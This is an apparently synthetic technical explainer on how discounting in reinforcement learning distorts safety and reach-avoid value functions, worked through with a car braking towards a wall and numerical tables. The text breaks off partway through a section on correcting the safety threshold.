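# What discounting costs when an agent's objective is to never fail

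## What does it mean for an agent never to fail?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Most of these algorithms discount, which means that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. Discounting suits a task such as winning a game quickly. In other tasks the agent must avoid failure indefinitely, such as keeping a robot from falling over, a car from hitting anything, or a power grid from collapsing. A discounted objective gives distant failures little weight, so the behaviour that scores best on it may still end in failure. Working out when this happens requires some definitions from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, and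 one small example is enough to introduce them.

### A car and a wall

A car drives along a straight road towards a wall. Its *state* is the information needed to work out what can happen next, which here is the distance d to the wall in metres and the speed v in metres per second. Ten times a second, a controller chooses an *action*, which is to accelerate, coast or brake. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results when the car follows a policy from some starting point. The example leaves out chance, so we can ask whether the car fails rather than how likely it is to fail.

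Suppose a car's brakes can reduce its speed by at most 8 metres per second every second, the limit in *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving models. *Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour* (2017) derives the braking distance by setting the work done by the brakes equal to the car's initial kinetic energy, which shows that the distance grows with the square of the speed. For this car the distance is v²/16 metres, where v is the speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h) it needs 6.25 metres to stop, and at twice that speed it needs 25 metres.

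The *failure set* contains the states that the agent must never enter. In the car example, these are the states with d below zero, where the front of the car has gone past the surface of the wall. The *safety margin* g(s) assigns each state s a number that is negative in the failure set and zero or positive outside it. For the car, the distance d can serve as the safety margin. Sign conventions vary between papers. From here on, a larger number always means safer, so signs are reversed in formulas from works that count a violation as positive, such as *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) and *Safe Score Matching* (2026).

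When the car is one metre from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second, its margin is +1 and it has not crashed, but it can no longer avoid crashing because it needs 6.25 metres to stop. Even with the brakes fully on, it hits the wall about a tenth of a second later at more than 9 metres per second. This is a *doomed state*, meaning a state outside the failure set from which no policy avoids failure. The *safe set* contains the states from which some policy avoids failure forever. For the car, these are the states with d at least v²/16, so the highest safe speed one metre from the wall is 4 metres per second.

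States from which failure is inevitable go by several names. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a robot vehicle two metres from a wall at 100 km/h, and *Inevitable collision states* uses its title as the term for individual states of this kind. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call them irrecoverable. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, call the safe set the viability kernel. They point out that a controller cannot simply check at each step that it is outside the failure set, because the check may become impossible to pass at some later step. They also note that a trajectory can stay inside the safe set indefinitely, but that once it leaves, it fails within a finite time.

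The delay between doom and failure is finite but can be long, and it causes most of the trouble with discounting. At 20 metres per second and 24 metres from the wall, the car is one metre short of the distance it needs to stop. Under full braking it rolls on for two seconds, with a positive margin at every step until it hits the wall at 4 metres per second. For a car, the delay cannot exceed the time it takes to stop, which here is 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps at ten steps a second. Thomas and colleagues base their method on a similar assumption, that failure follows within some fixed number of steps after the agent enters an irrecoverable state. A drone with twenty minutes of battery and no landing site within thirty minutes' flight is doomed for twenty minutes before it fails, or 12,000 steps at the same rate.

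Doomed states also occur in more realistic driving tests. *ReactBench-AD* inserts an object into a car's path and labels the collision unavoidable if no constant braking rate up to the maximum would prevent it. At a look-ahead time of half a second, collisions were unavoidable by this criterion in 22% of the samples in one test set and 28% in the other. At longer look-ahead times, none were. The criterion covers only braking along the original path, so swerving might have prevented some of these collisions.

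The boundary of the car's safe set is a one-line formula, which is unusual. LaValle writes that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state of a complex system lies in the region of inevitable collision. According to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), the existing numerical methods, which divide the state space into a grid, may classify unsafe states as safe at any finite resolution. Some errors about safety therefore have nothing to do with discounting, and we have to distinguish them from those that do.

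### The sum and the worst moment

Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, give the usual goal of reinforcement learning as the policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory. A sum is a poor fit for a requirement that must hold at every moment. Suppose a designer wants the car to keep clear of the wall and sets the reward at each step equal to the distance from it. Here are two drives of five steps, with the distances in metres and no discount:

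| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum | Worst moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Drive B | 6 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 6 | 17 | −1 |

Drive B hits the wall at step 2, backs off and finishes well away from it. Its sum is nearly twice that of drive A because the good moments offset the bad one. But its minimum stays at −1 whatever the car does before or after the crash.

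A penalty for crashing can change which drive scores higher, but only if it is large enough. With a penalty of 5, drive B still leads 12 to 9, and only a penalty above 8 reverses the order. Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough finite penalty always exists for deterministic systems, but the required size depends on the discount factor and on how the system moves, and a designer often cannot compute it.

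The alternative is to make the worst moment itself the objective. Fisac, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gets there in one step: a margin is non-negative at all times exactly when its smallest value over time is non-negative. This turns an endless list of conditions into a single number, and the *safety value* of a state is the best such number that any policy can achieve from there:

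V(s) = max over policies of min over t ≥ 0 of g(s_t)

Here s_t is the state after t steps. The safety value V(s) is negative exactly when failure is unavoidable. For a car moving towards the wall at distance d and speed v, the best policy is to brake at once, and its smallest distance from the wall is then d − v²/16. At one metre and 10 metres per second, the safety value is −5.25. (The formula lets the car continue past the wall's surface, so this is an overshoot of 5.25 metres.) At 24 metres and 20 metres per second, the margin is +24 but the safety value is −1, so the car can no longer avoid the wall.

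Authors vary the definition to suit their purposes. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an opponent who picks the worst disturbances, such as gusts of wind, so a positive value means the agent can stay safe under any of them. Ganai and colleagues record only violations, which makes the value zero for every safe state. That version separates safe states from doomed ones equally well but no longer measures the margin of safety.

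### Reaching a target without failing first

A car that never leaves its parking space has an excellent safety value, and Hsu and colleagues note that robots, too, can typically stay safe by standing still. Most real tasks also require the agent to reach a goal, so Hsu and colleagues add a *target set* of states that it should reach. A *reach-avoid problem* is the task of reaching the target set without first entering the failure set, and the reach-avoid set contains all the states from which some policy can do this.

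Its value needs a second margin, ℓ(s), which is zero or positive inside the target set and negative outside it. With the signs reversed, the definition of Hsu and colleagues reads:

V(s) = max over policies and over τ ≥ 0 of min { ℓ(s_τ), min over t ≤ τ of g(s_t) }

The time τ is when the agent counts as having arrived. The score for τ is the smaller of the target margin on arrival and the worst safety margin on the way there. The value is the highest score over all policies and choices of τ, and it is zero or positive exactly when the agent can reach the target without failing first. *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that pure reaching and pure avoiding are special cases, each given by a suitable choice of margins.

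The reach-avoid set can differ from the overlap of the states that can reach the target and the states that can stay safe, so one cannot find it by solving the two problems separately and intersecting the answers. Hsu and colleagues give two reasons for this, and the car illustrates both.

The wall could instead be a flimsy barrier that the car must not touch, with the target behind it and no way round. From 30 metres away at 10 metres per second, the car can reach the target by driving through the barrier, or stay safe forever by stopping. The state therefore belongs to both sets. But no single policy reaches the target and stays safe, so the state lies outside the reach-avoid set, and the overlap of the two sets is too large.

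A reach-avoid objective can also be too weak. Suppose the target is the last metre of road before the wall. A car three metres from the wall at 10 metres per second cannot avoid hitting it, and has a safety value of −3.25. But the car enters the target first, and since the reach-avoid problem ends on arrival, its starting state counts as a success. In continuous time, the state's reach-avoid value is +0.5, which the car attains half a metre from the wall. Hsu and colleagues find this property useful for "not before" rules, such as one that forbids a self-driving car from entering an intersection until it has reached a point where any conflicting traffic can see it. A designer who cares about what happens after arrival has to include that in the target, for instance by requiring the car to be stationary in the last metre.

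### Discounting, fixed horizons and short episodes

None of the values so far has a time limit. Algorithms introduce one through the discount, the planning horizon, or the way they collect training data, and the effects differ.

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of an outcome for each step of delay, so a reward k steps away has weight γ to the power k. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), the *effective horizon*, which is roughly how many steps of the future count. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. According to *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), a discounted sum equals an ordinary sum in a world that ends with probability 1−γ after every step and so lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. According to the same work, people often mistake the discounted setting for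 one with an infinite horizon.

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry weight. With γ = 0.99, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore defines the horizon by the share of weight one is willing to ignore, and a share of 5% gives 299 steps. How much time a horizon covers also depends on the length of a step. A hundred steps take ten seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second, but only one second if it acts a hundred times a second.

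The doomed car at 24 metres crashes after 20 steps. With γ = 0.99 the crash keeps 82% of its weight, and with γ = 0.9, an effective horizon of one second, it keeps 12%. The drone crashes after 12,000 steps, so even with γ = 0.99 its crash has a weight below 10⁻⁵². The safety value can be discounted too, although it has no sum to keep finite. The reason is that learning algorithms rely on the update being a contraction in order to converge, and the undiscounted update is not one.

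Planning to a *fixed horizon* of H steps instead gives full weight to everything up to step H and ignores everything after it. A planner with a horizon of 15 steps finds no collision when it checks full braking from 24 metres, because the impact comes at step 20. But a finite sum needs no discount, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) says that a fixed horizon has the advantage of avoiding discounting's bias towards short-term reward.

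*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) includes a two-state puzzle that shows how a fixed number of steps differs from an endless game with discounting. In state A the agent can stay, for no reward, or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every step from then on. If entering B counts as failure, the agent should never jump. When the game stops after a known number of steps, the best policy is to wait and jump at the last step, so the agent fails however long the game is. When the game never stops but the agent discounts, a jump is worth 1 − γ/(1−γ). This is positive only for γ below one half, so an agent with a larger γ stays in A forever and never fails.

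Training on *short episodes* is less visible, because the stated objective may have no end. An episode is one run of the task, and for practical reasons the simulator often cuts it off after a set number of steps and starts again. If the algorithm treats the cut-off as a real ending, nothing beyond it affects what the agent learns. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, to travel as far as possible in a limited time and let it observe how much time remained. It learned to throw itself forward as time ran out, in what they call a "photo finish", and would have fallen had the run continued. When they credited the last state of each episode with its estimated future value, a robot trained on 200-step episodes hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

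## Why do learning algorithms discount a goal that has no discount in it?

The safety value is the worst margin over an endless future, and no program can check an endless future step by step. The usual way round this is dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The worst moment from now on is either the present moment or a later one, so the safety value satisfies

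V(s) = min { g(s), max over actions of V(s') }

where s' is the state that follows s after the chosen action. This *safety equation* contains no discount, and the safety value solves it exactly. Unfortunately other functions solve it too, and an algorithm that learns from experience may end up at one of them.

### An equation with false solutions

Consider an agent that alternates between two states, A and B, and has no other option. The margin is 1 in A and 2 in B. The agent never fails, and the smallest margin it meets is 1 wherever it starts, so both safety values are 1. For this loop the safety equation reads

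V(A) = min { 1, V(B) } and V(B) = min { 2, V(A) }

Setting both values to 1 solves the equation, but so does setting both to 0, −3, or any other number up to 1. A value of −3 means that failure is unavoidable, which is false here. It still solves the equation because the equation only relates each state's value to its successor's, and in a loop two wrong values can be consistent.

The same thing happens in every system with a bounded margin. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) clips the margin to lie between −L and L, and points out that any constant below −L then solves the equation. The constant is smaller than every margin, so the minimum is always the constant. Under such a solution, failure is unavoidable from every state.

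A false solution to the safety equation can only be too low. Suppose U is any solution and the agent always takes the action that leads to the highest U. By the safety equation, U never falls along this path and never exceeds the margin, so every margin on the path is at least as large as U was at the start. The true safety value is therefore at least U. This means a false solution never labels a doomed state safe, though it can label a safe state doomed. It can still be useless, because if it gives every state the same value, the agent has no reason to prefer braking to accelerating.

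### Why the starting guess matters

The standard way to solve the equation is *value iteration*. It starts from a guess, replaces the value of every state by the right-hand side of the equation, and repeats. The replacement step is the Bellman operator. Here is what it does to the loop from three different guesses, with the value of A first and that of B second:

| Starting guess | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
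|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 (the margin) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −3, −3 |
| 5, −3 | −3, 2 | 1, −3 | −3, 1 | 1, −3 |

Value iteration finds the right answer in one round if it starts from the margin, but if it starts from −3, it stays at −3. In the last row, a single wrong value moves around the loop forever.

Starting from the margin works in general. After k rounds, the value of a state is the highest minimum margin the agent can achieve over the next k steps, so each round adds one step of look-ahead. The value never rises from one round to the next, and it cannot fall below the safety value. The doomed car 24 metres from the wall starts with a value of +24, which turns negative after about 20 rounds, when the look-ahead reaches the impact.

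Akametalu and colleagues tried different starting values on a small test problem. An object on a line can accelerate by up to 2 units in either direction, and it must keep its position between 0 and 4 and its velocity between −3 and 3. Undiscounted value iteration failed to converge when all values started at zero. States well inside the safe set need positive values, but the maximum over zeros is zero and the minimum cannot exceed it, so the values can never become positive. Discounted value iteration, also started from zero, came within 0.0003 of the solution it had reached from its usual starting values.

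Starting from the margin is the standard method on a grid with a known model of the system. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) also needs no discount to converge, because it works within a bounded time horizon and carries the values backwards from the end. But grids become too large as state variables are added. Akametalu and colleagues used 161 points for each of two state variables, or 25,921 points in total. The same resolution for 18 variables would take about 5 × 10³⁹ points. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit of grid methods at about five variables.

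Reinforcement learning avoids the grid by learning from the states that the agent visits. In *temporal-difference learning*, each observed step from s to s' moves the stored value of s a little towards the right-hand side of the equation. For large problems, a neural network stores the values. Its weights usually start random, and an update for one state also changes the values of others. Even a network that began at the margin could therefore fall below the true value somewhere during training, and around a loop no update would raise it again. The training signal can't be used to detect a false solution, because it measures the gap between the two sides of the equation, which is zero at a false solution.

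### How a discount removes the false solutions

A learning algorithm needs an update that corrects any starting guess. A *contraction* does this because it multiplies the distance between any two value estimates, meaning their largest difference at any state, by at most a fixed factor below 1. The undiscounted update is not a contraction, since in the loop it keeps the estimates −3 and −4 exactly 1 apart however often it runs.

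The discounted version came out of the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018, in the paper by Akametalu and colleagues and in Akametalu's doctoral thesis, *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Akametalu, 2018). The thesis deals with robots whose models improve as they collect data. Without a discount, the computation has to start again from the margin each time the model changes. The discount makes the update a contraction, so the computation can start from the previous solution instead. In a pursuit game on the finer of two grids, reusing the old solution cut the computation from 417 to 309 seconds when the evader became more agile, but only from 301 to 297 seconds when the pursuer did.

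Discounting a minimum by multiplying each margin by γ for every step of delay would shrink positive margins towards zero, so the minimum would fall in the distant future, which discounting is meant to neglect. Akametalu and colleagues therefore subtract the upper bound L from every margin, which makes them all zero or negative, then discount, and add L back afterwards. They also sketch how to learn the result from samples, but leave the experiments to future work.

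Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, took that step, with three of the same authors and a different equation:

V(s) = (1−γ) g(s) + γ min { g(s), max over actions of V(s') }

The solution to the discounted safety equation is the *discounted safety value*. Setting γ to 1 gives the undiscounted safety equation. According to Ganai and colleagues, the 2018 and 2019 forms are the same if the margin records only whether a state is a failure.

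To prove that this update is a contraction, suppose two estimates V and W differ by at most D at any state.

- The term (1−γ)g(s) is the same for both, so it cancels when one subtracts one result from the other.
- The best next value under V and the best next value under W differ by at most D. If no single value changes by more than D, neither does the largest of them.
- Taking the minimum with the same g(s) cannot widen the difference.
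- Multiplying by γ shrinks it to at most γD.

One update shrinks the distance between the estimates to at most γ times what it was. If two different solutions existed, the update would leave both unchanged but also bring them closer together, which is impossible. There is exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting estimates.

In the loop with γ = 0.9, that solution is 1 for A and 1.1 for B. Starting from −3 in both states, where the undiscounted update was stuck, the discounted update makes both values positive after 11 rounds. Discounting makes the solution unique, but it slightly overestimates the safety value of B, which is actually 1.

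The contraction is necessary but not sufficient to prove that the practical algorithms converge. Hsu and colleagues proved convergence for their reach-avoid version of *Q-learning*, a method that stores a value for each state-action pair. Their proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, unlimited exploration, and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. They note that the versions with neural networks lack this guarantee, so the support for those is empirical. Fisac and colleagues compared safe sets computed by Q-learning with analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

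*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2026, still justifies the discount on the grounds that the update is not a contraction without it. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a discounted update to learn from recordings of extreme driving which states a car can still recover from. According to *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026), the early work did not establish an exact match between the learning update and a safety value defined in continuous time.

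### Reading the discount as a chance of stopping

Hsu and colleagues treat 1−γ as the chance that the episode ends after the current step, as is done with a discounted sum, which makes the discounted equation look less arbitrary. If the episode ends, only the present margin, g(s), counts. If it continues, the score is the smaller of the present margin and the value of what follows. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the discounted equation.

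This works for one step at a time but not for a whole run. Suppose the margins along a path are 1, then 3, then 0 forever, and γ = 0.9. If the episode had a 10% chance of ending after each step, the worst margin would average 0.19, but the discounted equation gives 0.37. The equation averages over the later endings before it takes the minimum, so high margins in some endings partly offset low margins in others.

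### What a discount factor close to 1 costs

As γ approaches 1, the discounted safety value approaches the true one, and Hsu and colleagues used a γ of 0.9999 in one experiment. But raising γ also weakens the contraction, which causes two problems.

The first reason is that discounting limits how long learning takes. After k rounds, the remaining error is at most γᵏ times the initial error. Cutting it to a hundredth takes up to about 4.6/(1−γ) rounds, which is 459 for γ = 0.99 and about 46,000 for γ = 0.9999. These are upper limits, and a good starting point can require far fewer rounds. Starting from the margin, the discounted loop reaches its solution in one round. Learning is slow when a wrong value keeps returning around a loop, because it loses only a fraction 1−γ of its error each time. A network with random initial weights may contain many such values.

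The other cost is that small errors accumulate. A neural network never reproduces its training target exactly. If each update is off by up to ε, an estimate inherits γ times the error of the next state's value and adds a new ε, so the total can grow to

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ)

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon. It also limits what a stopping test can guarantee. Akametalu and colleagues cite a standard result that an estimate lies no further from the solution than 1/(1−γ) times the change that one more update would make. They stopped their runs when successive rounds differed by less than 0.001. The table applies that threshold, and an update error of one centimetre, to two discount factors:

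| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 100 steps | 10,000 steps |
| The same at ten steps a second | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Rounds that cut the initial error to 1% | 459 | about 46,000 |
| Largest final error if each update is off by 1 cm | 1 m | 100 m |
| Largest error after stopping at a change of 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |

With γ = 0.9999, the stopping test would guarantee very little in this problem, where the object must stay within a corridor 4 units wide.

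The worst case can occur even with a parked car. The car stands one metre from the wall, so its margin and its safety value are both 1. If every update comes out one centimetre too low, the learned value settles at 1 − 0.01/(1−γ), which is 0 for γ = 0.99 and −99 for γ = 0.9999. Updates that come out one centimetre too high raise the value only to 1.01, because the minimum in the equation never exceeds the margin.

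For a doomed state, errors that are too high can also build up, but only over the steps until the worst moment. The car at 24 metres stops after 25 steps, so one-centimetre errors can raise its value by at most 26 centimetres, which is not enough to hide a one-metre overshoot. The drone runs out of battery after 12,000 steps, and with γ = 0.9999 its errors can add up to about 7,000 times the error of a single update, so approximation errors could make a doomed state look safe when failure is slow. Real errors vary in sign and partly cancel, which these figures ignore.

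In *λ-Reachability* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, Chen, Li and colleagues describe a related weakness of learning one step at a time. Each training target relies on the current estimate for the next state, which is usually poor early in training, and information about a distant failure moves back only one step per update. Scoring complete recorded runs would avoid this, but such runs are hard to collect, and the scores vary widely from run to run. With the 2019 equation, they write, training is stable only if γ is below 1, but the values are accurate only as γ approaches 1. In their comparison, they raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99 for the standard method, so even at the end of training its effective horizon was 100 steps.

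## Which states does a discounted safety value get wrong?

In a pure safety problem, the discounted safety value is never below the true one, so its only mistake is to classify some states as safe when failure is unavoidable. In a reach-avoid problem, the discounted value is never above the true one, so it can only err by rejecting states from which the agent could reach the target safely. Both facts have one-line proofs and apply to the exact solution of the discounted equation. Approximating that solution with a neural network adds further errors.

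### Why the safety value comes out too high

The proofs feed the true value into the discounted update and check whether it goes up or down. The 2019 equation of Fisac and colleagues turns the true safety value V into

(1−γ) g(s) + γ min { g(s), max over actions of V(s') } = (1−γ) g(s) + γ V(s) ≥ V(s)

The equality holds because V solves the undiscounted safety equation, and the inequality because the worst margin from now on cannot exceed the present margin. So one update never lowers a state's value.

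Later updates cannot lower the estimate, because the update is *monotone*, meaning that raising its inputs never lowers any of its outputs. The first update raised V, so the second result is at least as high as the first, and so on. The update is also a contraction, so the sequence converges to the discounted safety value, which is therefore at least V in every state.

The discounted value also never exceeds the present margin g, since it is a weighted average of g and something no larger than g, so it lies between V and g. States in the failure set have a negative g, so they always look failed, and states in the safe set have a non-negative V, so they always look safe. Discounting can therefore misclassify only the doomed states, where g is non-negative but V is negative. Lowering γ moves weight from the future to the present margin, so more of the doomed states look safe, and at γ = 0 they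 all do.

The exact solution of the 2019 equation classifies all safe states as safe, and usually some doomed ones too. However, *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2019 method as learning a conservative approximation to the viability kernel, which would leave out some safe states.

### How long a doomed state looks safe

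Suppose the margin is 1 for N steps and then −m forever, whatever the agent does. The true safety value is −m from the start. Once the failure has happened, the discounted value is also −m. One step earlier it is (1−γ) × 1 + γ × (−m), which can be written as 1 − γ(1+m). Each further step back multiplies the distance below 1 by γ again, so N steps before the failure the discounted value is

1 − (1+m) γᴺ

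This is positive as soon as γᴺ falls below 1/(1+m). The table gives the smallest N at which the doomed state looks safe.

| Depth of the failure | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 96 | 954 |
| m = 1 | 7 | 69 | 693 | 6,932 |
| m = 10 | 23 | 239 | 2,397 | 23,978 |

When the failure is as deep as the margin before it (m = 1), the discounted value wrongly rates a state as safe if the failure is more than about 0.7 effective horizons away. When the failure is a tenth as deep (m = 0.1), that distance falls to about a tenth of a horizon. The distance depends on the failure's depth relative to the earlier margin, so multiplying the whole margin function by a constant does not change it. Making only the failures deeper increases the distance slowly. At γ = 0.99, a failure a thousand times as deep as the earlier margin is still missed from 688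 steps away.

If the drone that is doomed for 12,000 steps before it falls has a margin of 1 in the air and −1 once its battery is empty, its discounted value with γ = 0.999 turns negative only when 692 steps remain, 69 seconds before the fall. With γ = 0.99, the value turns negative less than seven seconds before the fall.

The discount can also change which action scores best. Suppose an agent cannot avoid failure, has a margin of 1 for now, and can choose between a failure of depth 1 after 10 steps and one of depth 2 after 500 steps. The shallower failure is better under the true safety value, which is −1. With γ = 0.99, the early failure scores −0.81 and the late one +0.98. An agent maximizing the discounted value would therefore choose the worse failure because it comes later, and the state would be classified as safe because its value is positive.

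The problem is worse for the car approaching the wall because the margin shrinks gradually. The doomed car at 24 metres hits the wall after two seconds, within the ten-second effective horizon of γ = 0.99, yet its discounted safety value is +1.09. The car overshoots by only one metre, and the equation averages this overshoot with the large distances at the start of braking. The value turns negative only when γ is above about 0.9953, which gives an effective horizon of 21 seconds.

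The same calculation gives the distance at which a car doing 20 metres per second starts to look safe, and the speed at which it hits the wall if it brakes fully from there:

| Discount factor | Distance that looks sufficient | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.7 m | 14.6 m/s |
| 0.99 | 22.9 m | 5.8 m/s |
| 0.999 | 24.8 m | 1.9 m/s |
| 0.9999 | 24.98 m | 0.6 m/s |
| none | 25 m | no impact |

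These are the best outcomes a safety system can achieve if it lets the car drive freely until the discounted value reaches zero and then brakes as hard as possible. At γ = 0.99, it would brake about two metres too late.

### When the random ending gives the same answer

In the N-step example, 1−γ can be read as the chance that the run stops at each step, though this reading does not work for every run. The run stops before the failure with probability 1 − γᴺ, and its worst margin is then 1. Otherwise its worst margin is −m. The average worst margin is 1 − (1+m)γᴺ, which is exactly the discounted safety value.

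The match depends on the margin never rising along the path. The value of continuing then never exceeds the present margin, so the minimum in the equation is always the value of continuing, and the equation becomes simply an average. The braking car also meets this condition.

If the margin rises before it falls, the two can disagree even about the sign. Suppose a robot squeezes past a doorpost with a margin of 0.1, then has a margin of 1 for 100 steps, and then −1 forever. With γ = 0.99:

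- The true safety value at the doorpost is −1.
- The worst margin up to a random ending averages −0.30.
- The discounted safety value is +0.1.

One step past the doorpost, the discounted value is 0.27 because the failure is 100 steps away. At the doorpost, the equation takes the smaller of 0.27 and the present margin of 0.1, so the failure does not affect the result. In general, the minimum of an average is never below the average of the minimums. The discounted value is therefore at least as high as the random-ending average, and anyone who relies on the random-ending reading will underestimate how optimistic the discounted value is.

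Reading discounting as a random end to the task is exact if the margin is replaced with a label. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) labels safe states 1 and unsafe states 0, then multiplies the labels along the path, so a single violation makes the product zero for good. The paper proves that the resulting discounted value equals the probability that no violation happens before the random ending, including in systems that involve chance. This value still overestimates safety in an endless task. At γ = 0.99, a state that is certain to fail in 100 steps gets a survival probability of 63%.

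### Why the reach-avoid value comes out too low

In a reach-avoid problem the agent chooses when to count as having arrived, so it always has the option of stopping now. That option is worth the smaller of the two present margins, min { ℓ(s), g(s) }. Hsu and colleagues give it the weight 1−γ in their discounted equation:

V(s) = (1−γ) min { ℓ(s), g(s) } + γ min { g(s), max { ℓ(s), max over actions of V(s') } }

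Applying the update to the true reach-avoid value V gives (1−γ) min { ℓ(s), g(s) } + γ V(s). The min term is the value of stopping now, and V(s) is the value of the agent's best option, so the result is at most V(s). This update is also monotone, so repeating it never raises the value, and the discounted reach-avoid value is at most V in every state. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* that the update remains a monotone contraction when an opponent chooses the worst disturbances, so the argument holds there too.

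Both errors arise because discounting works as if the run might end at any moment and the agent were scored on where it is then. An early ending helps an agent that only has to avoid failure, because later steps can lower its worst margin but never raise it. But an agent still on its way to a target loses its chance to arrive if the run ends early.

Discounting causes the opposite error when the agent has a target to reach. Suppose the agent is never near failure, its target margin is −1 for N steps, and it then reaches the target and stays there with a target margin of m. The true value is m, provided the safety margin is at least as large. The discounted value is −1 + (1+m)γᴺ, which is the earlier formula with the sign reversed, so the table above applies here too. With m = 1 and γ = 0.99, a target 69 or more steps away gets a negative value and so appears unreachable, however safe the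 route.

The same practical question can be posed as a safety problem or a reach-avoid problem, and discounting can cause opposite errors in the two forms. At 30 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, the car can stop with five metres to spare. In the pure safety problem, it is correctly classified as safe at any discount factor. In a reach-avoid problem whose target is a speed of at most 1 metre per second, with target margin 1 − v, the true value is +1, but the discounted value at γ = 0.99 is −1.40. More distance would not help, because the shortfall comes from the 25 steps the car takes to slow down. Increasing γ to 0.999 raises the value to +0.74.

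### What the theorem of Hsu and colleagues guarantees

Hsu and colleagues point out that the safety-only equation has no such guarantee of caution, and they state the reach-avoid result as a theorem about sets. Call the states with a non-negative discounted value the discounted reach-avoid set. The theorem has two parts:

- For any two discount factors below 1, the set for the smaller one lies inside the set for the larger one, and both lie inside the true reach-avoid set.
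- As γ approaches 1, the discounted set converges to the true one in Hausdorff distance. This means that for any distance one chooses, however small, every state in the true set has a state of the discounted set within that distance once γ is close enough to 1.

The first part needs no special conditions. It follows from the same argument as before, since a smaller γ gives more weight to stopping now. Under the exact discounted value, a state therefore counts as successful only if the agent can succeed from it. The trained networks still misclassified some states, with false-success rates between 6.6% and 23.3%. Hsu and colleagues, who trained them, illustrated the theorem with a point that moves steadily upwards past obstacles and can only steer sideways. At low γ, the states that counted as successful lay close to the target, and the set grew towards the true success set as γ increased.

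The second part requires the true reach-avoid set to have an interior, so it cannot be just a line or a few isolated points. The true value must also not be constant around any point where it equals zero. The proof relies on there being, near every state in the set, a state whose value is strictly positive and therefore stays positive when the error from the discount is small enough. There is no such state nearby if the value is zero everywhere around a point.

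A designer can easily violate this second condition by accident. Suppose the car must stop completely and the target margin is −v, which is zero when the car is stationary and negative otherwise. Every car that can stop in time then has a true value of zero, so the value is flat at zero and violates the condition. The discounted value of a moving car is negative for every γ below 1, so the discounted set contains only cars that have already stopped. At 20 metres per second, the discounted value is still −0.026 for γ = 0.9999. Accepting any speed up to 1 metre per second, as above, removes the problem.

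Even when the conditions hold, the theorem does not specify how close to 1 the discount factor γ must be. By the mirror formula, the required γ depends on how many steps away the target is, and no single γ below 1 is enough for targets at every distance.

### Correcting the threshold

If the discounted safety value is too high, one could demand more than zero before calling a state safe. Akametalu and colleagues worked out how much more for their 2018 equation. For a given policy, with L as the upper bound on the margin, that equation amounts to

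Z = L + min over t ≥ 0 of γᵗ (g(s_t) − L)

and the discounted value Z(s) is the highest Z that any policy achieves. The terms g − L are never positive, so discounting moves them up towards zero, and Z(s) is at least V(s). If the worst margin comes after τ steps, the error is also bounded from above:

V(s) ≤ Z(s) ≤ V(s) + (L − V(s)) (1 − γ^τ)

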